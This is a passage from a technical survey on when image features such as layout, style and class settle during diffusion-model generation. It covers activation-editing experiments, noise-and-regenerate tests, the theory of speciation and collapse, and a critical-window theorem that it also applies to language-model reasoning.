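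Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Numerosity in Diffusion Models*, found that in a fine-tuned FLUX.1-dev, a given starting noise also kept objects in similar positions across prompts. When they wrote a layout with the right number of objects into the noise, accuracy on a synthetic counting test rose from 20 to 85 percent.

So the noise supplies a default layout, which wording about position in the prompt can override. The first-step overlap of 0.26 therefore plausibly contains information about the particular image. First-step predictions should be less accurate with a stochastic sampler than with DDIM, because some of the noise that will shape the layout hasn't been sampled yet.

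### Early edits move objects, middle edits change style

Tinaz and colleagues also used the directions to edit images, changing only the activations at the bottleneck. To put an apple in the bottom-right quadrant, they added the "apple" directions in that quadrant and subtracted them everywhere else. To change the style, they added a single direction at every location. They limited each edit to one stage of generation: early (the first 40 percent of the run), middle (the next 40 percent) or final (the last 20 percent).

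They tested ten objects in four quadrants and counted a trial as a success when the object's centre ended up in the intended quadrant. For style, they used 1,000 prompts and three directions (a cartoon look, paintings, and sea and sand). For each direction, the table below shows how much closer the image came to the words for that style, as measured by CLIP. The last column shows LPIPS, a measure of visible difference from the unedited image.

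| Stage | Object in the right quadrant (chance: 25%) | Gain, cartoon | Gain, painting | Gain, sea and sand | Difference from the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80% | +0.010 | +0.009 | +0.003 | 0.653 |
| Middle | 35% | +0.019 | +0.015 | +0.028 | 0.385 |
| Final | 23% | +0.007 | +0.005 | +0.004 | 0.114 |

Early edits moved objects reliably. Middle edits succeeded only 35 percent of the time, which may not be better than chance. Ten objects and four quadrants make 40 combinations, so if each produced one image, 14 edits succeeded where chance predicts 10. Chance alone would produce 14 or more successes about one time in ten. When Tinaz and colleagues tried to move a large book to the top left during the middle stage, the book stayed where it was and a teacup in the top left turned into a second book, so the positions were already fixed but the objects in them could still change.

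Style edits, by contrast, worked in the middle of denoising, where they changed the picture's look while keeping its arrangement. Early edits rearranged the picture without giving it the intended style, and final edits changed little beyond texture.

Layout can therefore be read before it is fixed. The first step already contains a rough prediction of where things will go, and an edit that begins there can still move an object to a different quadrant four times out of five. The same kind of edit no longer works by the start of the middle stage, at step 20 of 50, when the image accounts for about 16 percent of the variance on Stable Diffusion's noise schedule. The early edits covered all of the first 20 steps, so the experiment doesn't show when in that stage the layout becomes fixed. These results suggest that a monitor could warn about a layout while there is still time to change it.

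### Two tests of style that seem to disagree

In the prompt-switching experiments of Sammani and colleagues, style was among the first things to lock, but here style edits work best in the middle stage. The conflict is partly about what "early" and "middle" mean. The middle stage begins at step 20 of 50, and in SDXL, switching the prompt to a new style could still change an image of a bowl of fruit until about halfway through generation, so an edit that starts at step 20 may be in time.

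The two methods also measure different things, so their results can differ without conflicting. Prompt switching measures how late a lasting change can begin and still work, while activation edits limited to one stage measure when a temporary change has an effect. A new prompt stays in place until the end, so a switch at step 5 also covers the middle stage. If style formed entirely between steps 20 and 30, a switch at step 5 would succeed and a switch at step 35 would fail, but an activation edit would work only in the middle stage.

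They also defined success differently. Sammani and colleagues asked a vision-language model whether the requested concept was in the image. Tinaz and colleagues counted any rise in CLIP similarity, however small. By that standard, 93 percent of middle-stage edits succeeded, but so did 69 percent of early edits and 78 percent of final ones. (The paper's text swaps the last two figures, but its table gives them correctly.) A random change would raise the similarity about half the time, so these percentages make weak edits look more effective than they are. In the middle stage, the average similarity rose from 0.199 to 0.220, which may be too small a change to affect a yes-or-no answer about whether the concept is present.

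The early failure also looks less complete when the gains are separated by direction. The sea and sand direction, which is more a setting than a style, has by far the largest difference between early and middle edits. For the cartoon and painting directions, early edits achieved more than half the gain of middle edits, though part of the early gain may come from the new composition.

The early edits may also have failed because the directions were wrong, even if style was open to change. Tinaz and colleagues picked the three style directions from the middle step and found their counterparts at the other steps by comparing the names on their lists. Those names are mostly objects, which makes them a poor way to recognise a style. The lists are also more mixed at the first step, where the average similarity between a direction's names and their common centre was 0.588, compared with 0.664 at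 the final step. Tinaz and colleagues did try a wide range of strengths for the cartoon look, and none produced it early on.

Other interventions don't settle the matter, because some of the Seurat tests in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* conflict with the watercolour example in *DifFRACT*. A direct test would give the model a style prompt only during steps 1 to 20, or only during steps 21 to 40, and a neutral prompt the rest of the time. The same judge would evaluate both conditions.

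### Why a failed edit may not mean a locked layout

Tinaz and colleagues used very different edit strengths at each stage. To move objects, they set the strength to 4,000 early, 400 in the middle and 1,000 at the end. They scaled these settings by the size of the activations, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. Still, the middle edit failed at a setting ten times lower than the one that worked early, so it may have been too weak. But the middle edits already distorted the pictures visibly, and a stronger edit might only have distorted them more. Plotting success against distortion for a range of strengths at each stage would show whether any strength works.

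They suggest that the early edits needed such a high setting because the U-Net's skip connections bypass the bottleneck, carrying activations straight from the shrinking half to the enlarging half. An edit at the bottleneck leaves these activations untouched, and the rest of the network may use them to restore what the edit removed. They also attribute the high setting to the pass without the prompt in classifier-free guidance. That explanation is less convincing if they edited only the prompted pass, since guidance multiplies any change made there several times over.

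Skip connections make it especially hard to compare stages, because the best place to edit may move during generation. *SharedSAE* (Lei and Yao, 2026) trained one autoencoder on four blocks of SDXL and all 50 steps, which made it possible to follow the same direction from block to block. Activity related to a concept began mainly in the shrinking half and shifted towards the middle and later blocks as the noise fell. If Stable Diffusion v1.4 behaves the same way, an edit at the bottleneck could lose its effect because the concept has moved elsewhere, while a different edit could still change the layout. We can therefore safely conclude only that, by the middle stage, this edit can no longer change the layout when applied at this strength in this block.

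The evidence that objects can be moved early is stronger, because a successful edit proves that the layout was not yet fixed. However, it comes from only ten common objects, in prompts that didn't specify where the objects should go.

### Evidence from diffusion transformers

Most recent image generators, including Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX, are transformers. They process the image at a single resolution and have no U-Net bottleneck, so an edit has fewer ways to leak. Tinaz and colleagues expect similar directions to appear in transformers because they think the training task shapes these directions more than the architecture does.

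There is reasonable evidence that diffusion transformers show an image's layout early in denoising. In *CAST*, the predicted clean image showed the main layout after about 11 percent of denoising in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, 14 percent in Qwen-Image-2512 and 21 percent in FLUX.2-dev. In these models, a monitor could read the layout from the predicted image this early, without access to the activations.

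Activations also predict how good the finished image will be. Guo, Wei and Jing (2026), in *Toward Early Quality Assessment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, trained small probes on Stable Diffusion 2 and three transformers. After 20 percent of the steps, the probes' rankings had a correlation of 0.99 with the final scores from ImageReward, a model that predicts which images people prefer. After 10 percent, the correlation was about 0.7. Part of this correlation could come from the probes recognising the prompt, since some prompts are easier to draw than others. But the probe must also have distinguished between images with the same prompt, because using it to pick the best of five starting noises for each prompt raised the average ImageReward score in Stable Diffusion 2 from 0.49 to 1.59. Guo and colleagues attribute the probes' success to the coarse layout, but the probes predict quality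 scores and would work equally well from other early signs.

Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026), in *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*, tested whether activations show when the prompt or object type was switched during a run. Much of a layer's activation at one step can be predicted from the step before, so they subtracted the predictable part and trained a single autoencoder on the remainder from all steps. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, they switched the prompt at one of four steps and used the five directions that changed most to identify the step, which was right 60 percent of the time, against 25 percent by chance. In DiT-XL/2, a transformer, they switched the object type at one of three steps, and a classifier using five directions was right 62 percent of the time, against 33 percent by chance. This method could give a much finer timeline than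 three separate autoencoders, but Yeung and colleagues leave open what the directions mean and whether they cause the changes.

Other studies have built autoencoders for transformers without testing when edits work. *TIDE* (2025) built them for PixArt, and *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning* (2025) steered some images in FLUX.1. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in *D-Scope* that an interpretable direction doesn't necessarily control the image. They found that some ways of choosing directions had larger effects in the target area but didn't consistently preserve the rest of the image.

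Choosing a layer also takes more care than the U-Net results suggest. In diffusion transformers, activations in the middle layers are the most useful for recognising objects. *We Have Been Interpreting Diffusion Transformer Backbone Behaviors Wrong* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the later layers still contain the information about objects, but that the network adds the signal it has to output on top, which makes the information harder to read. A probe that fails on a late layer may therefore succeed on an earlier one at the same denoising step. The paper found little evidence for the common explanation, which is that the network works from coarse to fine as the layers go deeper.

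None of these studies repeats the quadrant test on a transformer. Evidence from newer models supports early readability, but the evidence that activation edits no longer move objects by the middle of the run still comes only from Stable Diffusion v1.4.

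## Adding noise to a finished image and regenerating it

A failed prompt switch or activation edit may only mean that the intervention was too weak. Adding noise to a finished image and letting the model regenerate it avoids this problem because it requires no such intervention. The experimenter measures how much noise it takes to change a feature.

### How the test works

Suppose the prompt "a realistic photo of a person" has produced a picture of an old person. The experimenter mixes this picture with new noise to a chosen level and runs a stochastic sampler for the remaining steps with the same prompt and guidance. A classifier labels the person in the new picture as old or not old. The experimenter repeats this many times, with new noise each time. The survival rate of old age at that noise level is the fraction of new pictures labeled old.

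Survival should be close to 100 percent with very little noise. Pure noise leaves nothing of the original, so survival falls to the rate at which the prompt produces old people anyway, say 30 percent. If the prompt had asked for "an old person", survival would stay near 100 percent at every noise level, because the prompt alone determines that the person is old.

The test measures whether a feature is settled because, in a well-trained model, a noised image is the same kind of state that the model passes through while generating that image, so regenerating from it reruns the process from that point with fresh randomness. The test can't show whether the feature is readable, because it uses no probe, or whether the feature is locked, because it doesn't try to change it.

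Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Breakdown of Local Denoising as Semantic Speciation*, give the exact relation for a perfect model. Let q_s be the probability, given the noisy state, that the finished image belongs to class s. The original and the regenerated image are then two independent draws from these probabilities, so they agree with probability

Σ_s q_s²

Averaged over images and noise, this is 1 when there is no noise and 1/L at full noise, for L equally common classes.

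The same agreement rate can arise in different ways. If every noisy state gives a 90 percent chance of one of two classes, the rate is 0.9² + 0.1², or 82 percent. The rate is also 82 percent if 64 percent of the states have completely settled the class and the other 36 percent give each class an even chance. Regenerating several times from the same noisy copy distinguishes the two cases.

### The 2024 ImageNet experiment

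Ho and colleagues used this test in 2020 but judged individual images by eye. In *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data*, Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart (2024) measured the results across 10,000 images, ten from each of the thousand classes in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They added a range of noise levels to each image and regenerated it with a model that works at 256 by 256 pixels. The model receives no class label or prompt, so its only information about the original class comes from the noisy image.

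They passed the original and regenerated images through ConvNeXt, an image classifier with a thousand classes, and compared the activations at every layer by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical patterns and near 0 for unrelated ones. The early layers respond to local features such as edges, and the final outputs, called logits, are the scores for each class.

The similarity of the logits dropped sharply around the middle of the 1,000 timesteps, where a_t, the image's share of the variance, is about 0.08. The similarity of the early layers began to fall at much lower noise, but declined smoothly. At noise levels beyond the class change, the early layers became the most similar. A dog regenerated as a jaguar kept its paws and ears, and the shape of a car's headlights reappeared in the armrests of a sofa. Sclocchi and colleagues found the same pattern with another family of classifiers.

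Ho and colleagues concluded that heavy noise preserves only large-scale features, but Sclocchi and colleagues disagree. The disagreement may partly be about terminology, since a low-level feature can be large. The early layers of ConvNeXt retain the image's layout, so the similarity between their activations for the original and regenerated images also depends on whether a bright area or an outline has stayed in the same place. Under this interpretation, Sclocchi and colleagues' result fits the evidence that the starting noise influences where an object appears more than what it is.

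The experiment is better evidence for the noise level at which the class changes than for how abruptly it changes. At each noise level, Sclocchi and colleagues plotted the most common similarity value among the 10,000 images. Suppose that images that keep their class score about 0.9 and images that lose it score about 0. The most common value would be about 0.9 when 60 percent of images keep their class and about 0 when only 40 percent do. The plotted line can therefore drop suddenly even if the share of images that keep their class falls slowly.

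### What later tests added

In *Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models*, Biroli, Bonnaire and colleagues (2024) measured the agreement rate directly. They trained models on five image sets with two classes each, such as pandas and seashores. Partway through generation, they copied the noisy image and finished both copies with independent noise. They then used a classifier with more than 95 percent accuracy to check whether the two results belonged to the same class. In all five sets, agreement fell from 1 at low noise to 0.5, the chance level for two classes, at high noise. The curves had a similar shape once the researchers rescaled the time axis.

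The noise level at which this happened varied widely. For pandas and seashores, theory predicted the change at an a_t of 0.33 for 16 by 16 pixel images and 0.08 for 32 by 32 pixel images, which roughly matched the measurements. The same distinction therefore settles earlier in generation in larger images, because more pixels carry evidence about it.

The class of part of an image settles later than the class of the whole. Liu, Zhang and colleagues repeated the ImageNet test on 100 photographs and on crops from them, which they enlarged to the model's full image size. The similarity of the logits fell at the lowest noise level for crops of 64 by 64 pixels, at a higher level for crops of 128 by 128, and at the highest level for the full image. These levels are rough because they regenerated each image only once per noise level. The model had trained on whole pictures, so some of the difference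 may come from how it handles enlarged crops.

*Concurrence of Symmetry Breaking and Nonlocality Phase Transitions in Diffusion Models* (2026) extends the evidence to two diffusion transformers, DiT-XL and Stable Diffusion 3. In both, the share of regenerated images with the wrong class rose around the noise levels where the model needed distant parts of the image to denoise a patch correctly.

Kang, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Data with Chains of Forward-Backward Diffusion Steps*, noised and regenerated images up to 100 times in a row, starting each time from the previous result. They ran 20 of these chains from each of 20 ImageNet photographs. When they noised the image to timestep 100 of 1,000, the deep layers of ConvNeXt kept their similarity to the original for longer than the early ones. The gap narrowed at timestep 400, and at 800 the deep layers lost their similarity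 slightly faster. This supports the reversal that Sclocchi and colleagues found, using averages instead of peaks, but the reversal is small.

The chains also show that a feature can survive one regeneration but change over many. If each round has a 99 percent chance of preserving a class, about 37 percent of images will keep it through 100 rounds. Such a class still counts as settled here, because the definition concerns a single rerun. In *The Physics of Data and Tasks*, Favero (2025) reports that the class transition also appears in language.

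### Merger times, a test without regeneration

Regenerating thousands of images takes a lot of compute. In *Cross-fluctuation phase transitions reveal sampling dynamics in diffusion models*, Ramachandran, Lal and Sra (2025) add noise to many images from two classes without regenerating them. They then compare the two classes' covariance matrices, which record how the numbers in each class's noised images vary together. Their main statistic, the normalised cross-fluctuation, is the cosine similarity between these matrices.

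Ramachandran and colleagues count the classes as merged once their largest eigenvalues (the variances along each class's most variable direction) differ by less than 1/400 of the largest eigenvalue in any class before noising. They call the first timestep where this happens the merger time, and set the similarity to exactly 1 from then on.

The jump in their curves therefore comes from the threshold and isn't evidence that classes settle abruptly. The merger time also depends heavily on the threshold. Noise multiplies the difference between the two eigenvalues by a_t. If the difference starts at 10 percent of the largest eigenvalue, the classes merge when a_t falls to 0.025. With a threshold of 1/100, they would merge at 0.1. Two classes whose largest eigenvalues are equal count as merged before any noise is added, even if their images are easy to tell apart.

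Merger times can still be useful. Ramachandran and colleagues used them to choose the steps at which to apply guidance for each class. With DiT-XL/2 on ImageNet, their method achieved an FID of 2.86, compared with 3.22 for an existing method that searches for the best guidance interval. FID measures the distance between generated and real images, so lower is better. Their method assumes a noise schedule in which the squared strengths of image and noise add up to 1, so it doesn't directly cover rectified-flow models. For models that meet this assumption, merger times can suggest which noise levels to test first, but only regenerating the image shows whether its class survives.

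### Choosing noise levels and sample sizes

If a feature survives with probability p, the standard error of the measured survival rate over n independent regenerations is √(p(1 − p)/n). If half of 200 regenerations keep the feature, the standard error is √(0.25/200), or about 3.5 percentage points, so the 95 percent confidence interval is about 7 points either way. The difference between two such rates has a standard error of 5 points, so a gap of less than about 10 points between neighbouring noise levels may be due to chance.

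It would be wasteful to space the noise levels finely from the start. A coarse pass over the whole range finds the interval where survival falls, and a second pass fills in that interval. Here is an example for the picture of the old person, with invented counts:

| Pass | a_t | Still old, out of 200 | Survival | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 0.80 | 199 | 99.5% | 0.5 |
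| Coarse | 0.60 | 197 | 98.5% | 0.9 |
| Coarse | 0.40 | 188 | 94% | 1.7 |
| Fine | 0.35 | 180 | 90% | 2.1 |
| Fine | 0.30 | 150 | 75% | 3.1 |
| Fine | 0.25 | 112 | 56% | 3.5 |
| Coarse | 0.20 | 84 | 42% | 3.5 |
| Coarse | 0.05 | 61 | 30.5% | 3.3 |

The floor is 30 percent, so the halfway mark between the floor and full survival is 65 percent. Survival falls to 65 percent at an a_t of about 0.27, with a standard error of roughly 0.01. Of the 70 percentage points between full survival and the floor, 52 are lost between a_t values of 0.40 and 0.20, so most of the critical window lies in that range. The window's lower end remains uncertain, and testing another level at 0.12 would help locate it. The eight levels require 1,600 regenerations for this one picture.

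*From Modes to Memories* (2026) describes a faster search for a related quantity, the noise level at which repeated denoising no longer retains an image. The method repeatedly halves the interval that contains this level. It works when an image lost at one noise level is also lost at every higher one, which held for all 16 images checked on Stable Diffusion. But the denoising in that test adds no new noise, so each trial has a definite result. With random regenerations, one unlucky batch near the middle can send the search into the wrong half, so testing a grid of noise levels is safer.

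The standard error of 3.5 points applies to 200 regenerations of one picture, or to one regeneration each of 200 pictures, but not to 20 regenerations each of ten pictures. If five of those ten pictures always keep the feature and five never do, the average is again 50 percent. But its standard error as an estimate for pictures in general is about 16 points, because the extra regenerations give more information about the same ten pictures without adding new ones.

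### What can distort the result

Classifiers learn from ordinary photographs, but regenerated images near the point where the class changes are often hybrids, like the jaguar with a dog's paws. A classifier that has to pick a class may go by the fur in one image and the outline in the next. Even on ordinary images, errors add up when the classifier labels both the original and the copy. If it is right 95 percent of the time on two classes and its errors are independent, the two labels will agree only 90.5 percent of the time even when every copy keeps its original's class. Labelling the originals by hand removes about half of this error, and an "unclear" option keeps the hybrids from being counted as either class.

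With a deterministic sampler, repeated runs from the same noisy copy agree completely, even when the copy is pure noise. Making a new noisy copy each time restores some variation, but the curve still differs from a stochastic sampler's. If a noisy state favours one of two classes by 70 to 30, an image regenerated with a stochastic sampler matches the original's class with probability 0.7² + 0.3², or 58 percent. A deterministic sampler that always went to the likelier class would match it 70 percent of the time, making the class look more settled than it is.

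Averaging across pictures can hide how sharp the change is. If ten pictures each lose their class suddenly, but at ten different noise levels, the average curve slopes gently even though each picture's curve is steep. Aligning the curves at each picture's own halfway point before averaging avoids this problem. If the individual curves were steep but their halfway points were scattered, a monitor couldn't rely on one fixed step for every image.

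Finally, a class may change because the model denoises badly, even though the noisy state still determines the class. For example, a photograph of a rare dog breed may become a common breed at low noise because the model can't draw the rare one. Starting from the model's own images reduces this risk, and so does checking that survival at pure noise equals the feature's rate in ordinary generation. Running the sampler with more steps also helps, because if survival rises, the shorter run was losing the feature through error.

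A further check follows from the formula of Liu, Zhang and colleagues. In a perfect model, two regenerations from one noisy copy agree with each other, on average, as often as either agrees with the original. If the regenerations agree with each other 95 percent of the time but with the original only 70 percent of the time, the model is consistently drawing something other than the original. For a monitor, the safest approach is to skip the noising and rerun from states saved during real generation, since those are the states the monitor will work with.

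## Why decisions fall in narrow windows

In the experiments so far, layout and colour were fixed before accessories and texture, and an image's class often changed within a limited range of noise levels. Two simple models of the data explain most of this. Modelling the images as a single cloud explains the order, and modelling them as a pair of clusters explains why a choice between categories can be abrupt.

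### Features that vary more emerge earlier

It helps to keep the image at full strength and scale only the noise, so that the noisy image is x_0 + s · e, where s = √((1 − a_t)/a_t) in the earlier notation.

Suppose the training images follow a single Gaussian distribution, and a patch of 100 by 100 pixels gets brighter or darker as a unit, with a standard deviation of 0.1 per pixel. The variance along the direction in which all 10,000 pixels change equally is 10,000 × 0.1², or 100. A single pixel that varies by the same amount on its own has a variance of only 0.01.

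Wang and Vastola (2023), in *Diffusion Models Generate Images Like Painters*, solved this case exactly for a deterministic sampler. Along a direction with variance v, the predicted clean image at noise s has already moved away from the average image by this fraction of its final distance:

√(v / (v + s²))

At s = √v the fraction is 0.71. Its square is one half, so half the variance has been recovered. The patch therefore emerges around s = 10 and the single pixel around s = 0.1. With a stochastic sampler, v / (v + s²) is also the correlation between the original value and the value after a rerun, so the same formula describes how a feature settles.

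In natural images, broad patterns have more variance than fine ones. Wang and Vastola note that in photographs of faces, gender, head orientation and skin colour account for more variance than glasses or hair texture. When they had Stable Diffusion draw a portrait of an aristocrat, the predicted clean image began as a generic face with blobs for the hair and body. A blob above the face later became a hat, and the fine details of the face and clothes came last.

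Variance may also explain why the colour of a table became fixed so early in the prompt-switching experiments, although a table is only one object. Changing the table from red to blue shifts thousands of pixels in the same direction, while earrings affect very few pixels.

The same solution gives the effect of a small push to the state partway through the run. Near pure noise, a push along the direction with variance 100 is multiplied by 10 in the finished image, and a push along the direction with variance 0.01 is multiplied by 0.1. By the end of the run, both factors are 1. Denoising removes a push made at any step in a direction along which images never vary. So random disturbances early in the run mostly change the layout, and late ones can change only details.

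Most of the information in a picture is in its fine details. In *On the Separability of Information in Diffusion Models* (presented at ICML 2026), Premkumar (2025) measured how much information a diffusion model supplies as it turns noise into an image, and how much of that links the image to its class label. For models that work directly on pixels, the label's share was between a ten-thousandth and a thousandth. The share is this small because neighbouring pixels determine one another very precisely, and the model needs a lot of information in the last steps to reproduce that precision, while a label with ten equally likely values carries at most about 3.3 bits.

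To find out where the label information comes from, Premkumar trained an encoder, without labels, to compress each image into two codes. The diffusion model received one code at low noise and the other at high noise. When the low-noise code covered only the last tenth of the time range, it did not group handwritten digits by value, but the high-noise code formed clear clusters. As the low-noise code covered more of the time range, it contained more information about the digit.

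This also explains why guidance works mainly in the early steps. In the last steps, the predictions with and without the prompt consist mostly of the same fine detail, which cancels when the sampler subtracts one from the other. The imbalance should be smaller in latent models such as Stable Diffusion, because they leave much of the fine detail to the decoder.

### A choice between two clusters

In a single Gaussian cloud, the outcome is settled gradually. The patch with variance 100 has recovered a tenth of its variance at s = 30 and nine tenths at s = 3.3, and its final value can fall anywhere in a continuous range. The choice between a cat and a dog is more abrupt because hardly any images lie halfway between them.

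The simplest model of such a choice has two equally common clusters, each with variance 1 in every direction, centred on +m and −m. Noise s widens both clusters to variance 1 + s². Given a noisy image y, the logarithm of the odds that it came from the plus cluster is 2 m·y / (1 + s²). If it really did come from there, the log-odds have

mean 2r² and standard deviation 2r, where r = |m| / √(1 + s²)

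The mean grows with the square of r and the spread only with r itself. When r is small, the evidence for the true cluster is lost in its own random variation, and when r is large, the evidence is overwhelming. Here are the numbers for |m| = 10:

| Noise s | r | Log-odds of the true cluster (mean ± standard deviation) | Best guess is right | Rerun ends in the same cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.02 ± 0.2 | 54% | 50.5% |
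| 20 | 0.5 | 0.5 ± 1 | 69% | 60% |
| 9.9 | 1 | 2 ± 2 | 84% | 78% |
| 4.9 | 2 | 8 ± 4 | 98% | 97% |
| 3.2 | 3 | 18 ± 6 | 99.9% | 99.8% |

Nearly all of the change happens as r rises from 0.5 to 2 and s falls from about 20 to 4.9, a range called the critical window. The best guess is always further along in this change than the reruns.

The number of steps the window spans depends on the schedule. For any large |m|, the noise falls by a factor of about four between r = 0.5 and r = 2. On the classic thousand-step image schedule, with |m| = 10, this drop takes about 200 steps, or a fifth of the run. If the sampler used 50 steps instead, the choice would settle over about ten of them. The window is still narrow compared with the whole range of noise levels, which covers a factor of more than 10,000 on this schedule.

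### Speciation and collapse

Biroli and colleagues call the moment when an image becomes committed to a class speciation. They give a formula for it that needs only the covariance matrix of the training data. If Λ is the matrix's largest eigenvalue, meaning the variance along the direction in which the images differ most, then

Λ · e^(−2t_S) = 1, so t_S = ½ log Λ

Their time t is zero at the clean image and increases with noise, and their e^(−2t) is a_t here. Speciation therefore happens when a_t = 1/Λ, which is a noise level of about √Λ. This is Wang and Vastola's rule applied to the direction that separates the classes. In the two-cluster example, the variance along m is 101, so the formula gives s = 10, where r is almost exactly 1.

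The rule also explains why larger images settle earlier. Λ for the pandas and seashores rose from 3.05 to 12.11 when the images had four times as many pixels. For a set of still larger images, with 12,288 numbers each, Λ was 60.5, which puts speciation at an a_t of about 0.017.

Before speciation, the state is close to pure noise and can still end in either class. Afterward, the model builds up features typical of that class. Biroli and colleagues also predict a later transition, collapse, after which the state is drawn to a single training image and reproduces it.

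To see why collapse happens, picture a ball of noise around each training image. At high noise the balls overlap so much that no single image stands out, and as the noise falls they shrink until they separate. From then on, a model that has learned the training set perfectly can only move towards the centre of the ball it is in. For Gaussian clusters with variance σ², n training images and d numbers per image, this happens at

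t_C = ½ log(1 + σ² / (n^(2/d) − 1))

With σ = 1, this becomes a_t = 1 − n^(−2/d). For a million training images of 3,072 numbers each, collapse would come at an a_t of about 0.009, when the picture is still almost entirely noise. Delaying collapse until a_t reached 0.9 would take 10^1536 training images.

Real image generators don't copy a training image every time, because their networks learn a smoother function than the one that fits the training images exactly. Biroli and colleagues had to train on as few as 200 images for one dataset and 2,000 for the others to produce collapse at all. Speciation does not depend on an exact fit. *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (2026), a survey, describes speciation as a property of the true data distribution, and memorisation as a result of fitting the training points exactly.

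The smoothing that prevents collapse may also skew how often each class of image appears. Biroli and colleagues suggest that a network that is too smooth around speciation could produce realistic images but, for example, too many pandas relative to seashores.

The formula for t_S assumes that the classes differ along the direction with the most variance. But according to the survey, speciation doesn't require clusters with different means. Two kinds of texture, for instance, might have the same average image, and the largest eigenvalue could then reflect something unrelated, such as overall brightness. *The Entropic Signature of Class Speciation in Diffusion Models* (2026) takes a more general criterion from work by Achilli and colleagues, which places speciation where the average evidence for a class is about as large as its random fluctuations. In the table above, this is the row with r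 = 1, where the log-odds have a mean and a standard deviation of 2.

### A theorem that also covers language models

These calculations assume Gaussian noise and particular shapes of data. *Blink of an eye* (Li, Karan and Chen, 2025) proves a result about the noise-and-regenerate test without either assumption. The result also holds when the test uses other kinds of degradation in place of Gaussian noise.

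Suppose a model draws spaniels, poodles and cats. If we add a little noise to a picture of a spaniel and have the model regenerate it, the result is a spaniel. With very heavy noise, it could be any of the three. The theorem gives conditions for an intermediate range of noise in which the result is still a dog, but of a random breed.

To state it, let S_init be the starting group (spaniels) and S_target a larger group that contains it (dogs). The total variation distance, TV, between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. It is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. For a small tolerance ε, define two noise levels:

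- T_start is the highest level at which noised members of S_target are still almost perfectly distinguishable from everything else, with TV of at least 1 − ε².
- T_end is the lowest level at which noised members of S_init are almost indistinguishable from noised members of S_target, with TV of at most ε.

If the experimenter adds noise to any level between T_end and T_start, then

TV(regenerated outputs, S_target) ≤ ε · (1 + max(1, W)/√2)

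where W is how common the outputs outside S_target are, divided by how common those inside it are. If half the pictures are dogs, W is 1, and with ε = 0.05 the bound is 0.085. The share of regenerated pictures with a collar, or with any other property, can then differ by at most 8.5 percentage points from the share among all the dogs the model draws.

The proof takes two steps. Above T_end, a noised spaniel looks almost the same as a noised dog of any breed, and running both through the same model can't make them easier to tell apart, so the first step adds at most ε to the distance. Below T_start, a noised dog hardly ever looks like a noised cat, so the full model completes it almost as a model of dogs alone would. The small difference between the two models adds the other term.

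A critical window is the range between two such results. For the choice of breed, it runs from the noise level above which a spaniel comes back as a dog of any breed to the level below which it comes back as a spaniel. Its width depends on the tolerance, ε. For the two clusters at |m| = 10 with ε = 0.1, the window runs from s = 39 down to s = 3.8. This is wider than the range from 20 to 4.9 because the definition requires near-certainty at both ends.

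The bound is much weaker for rare categories. If S_target makes up one percent of the outputs, W is 99 and the bound is about 71ε, which is uninformative unless ε is well below 0.014. A guarantee about a rare kind of harmful image would therefore require such images to be almost perfectly distinguishable from everything else at that noise level.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that T_end can also be higher than T_start, in which case there is no usable range and the theorem has no content. For example, the group "photographs taken in Paris" includes both the Eiffel Tower and people in kitchens. Tower and kitchen pictures remain distinguishable at noise levels where a Paris kitchen already looks just like a kitchen in Rome, so no amount of noise turns one Paris photograph into a random Paris photograph.

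The theorem's main assumptions about the process are that each degraded version depends only on the previous one and that the degradation works the same way for every group. It assumes nothing about the shape of the groups, and its bound doesn't grow with the number of pixels. An earlier theorem by Li and Chen applied only to Gaussian diffusion, restricted the shape of the groups, and gave a bound that grew with the number of pixels.

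Deleting tokens from the end of a text also satisfies this assumption. The "noise level" is the number of tokens deleted, and an autoregressive model regenerates the text by continuing from what is left. If a story is about a cat and the deletion removes every sign of the cat, the new story may be about a dog. Masked text diffusion also satisfies the assumption, but it degrades the text by masking tokens at random.

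Li and colleagues tested the prediction on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with five fill-in-the-blank sentences, including one that offered a choice between a pirate and a ninja jumping across a ship. They cut off the answer at different points and let the model continue, for a total of 10,000 generations. The probability of getting the same answers jumped exactly at the tokens that distinguished one option from the other.

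They also cut off models' written reasoning at successive points, using 400 questions from each of seven benchmarks, and generated 100 continuations from each cut. They counted a critical window whenever the chance of reaching the same final answer jumped by more than 50 percentage points from one cut to the next. On the MATH benchmark, 42 percent of Llama's solutions had such a window, compared with 30 percent for Phi-3 and 17 percent for Qwen-2.5. In one solution, the jump came where the model first wrote down the correct formula.

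Solutions with a window were less accurate on every benchmark and for every model, by between 3 and 73 percentage points. That doesn't show that abrupt decisions cause mistakes, because windows can appear only on questions where the model's answers vary, and those tend to be hard. When a question is so easy that the model always answers it correctly, even a complete restart gives the same answer, so no jump can occur.

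### Windows within windows

One run can pass through several windows. Suppose the two-cluster model has a second distinction, so that pictures show either animals or vehicles, with |m| = 40, and the animals are either cats or dogs, with |m| = 8 in an unrelated direction. The choice between animal and vehicle settles as s falls from 80 to 20, and the choice between cat and dog settles as s falls from 16 to 3.9. If a picture of a cat is noised to s = 18 and regenerated, the new picture will almost certainly show an animal, but about four times in ten it will show a dog.

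Li and colleagues describe such data as a tree. The root contains every kind of output, each branch a smaller group, and each leaf a single kind. When the groups separate clearly enough, every branching has its own noise level, and these levels fall from root to leaf. This condition is strict, since the windows in the example stay apart only because the larger distance is five times the smaller one. If it were only twice as large, the animal window would still be open when the cat window opened, and a rerun could change both decisions at once.

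The tree depends on both the data and how the process degrades it. Li and colleagues show that if the parts of a sequence are masked in a chosen order, their values settle in exactly the reverse order, so any sequence of decisions is possible. The coarse-to-fine order therefore results from applying Gaussian noise to images, and another kind of noise could give a different order for the same data.

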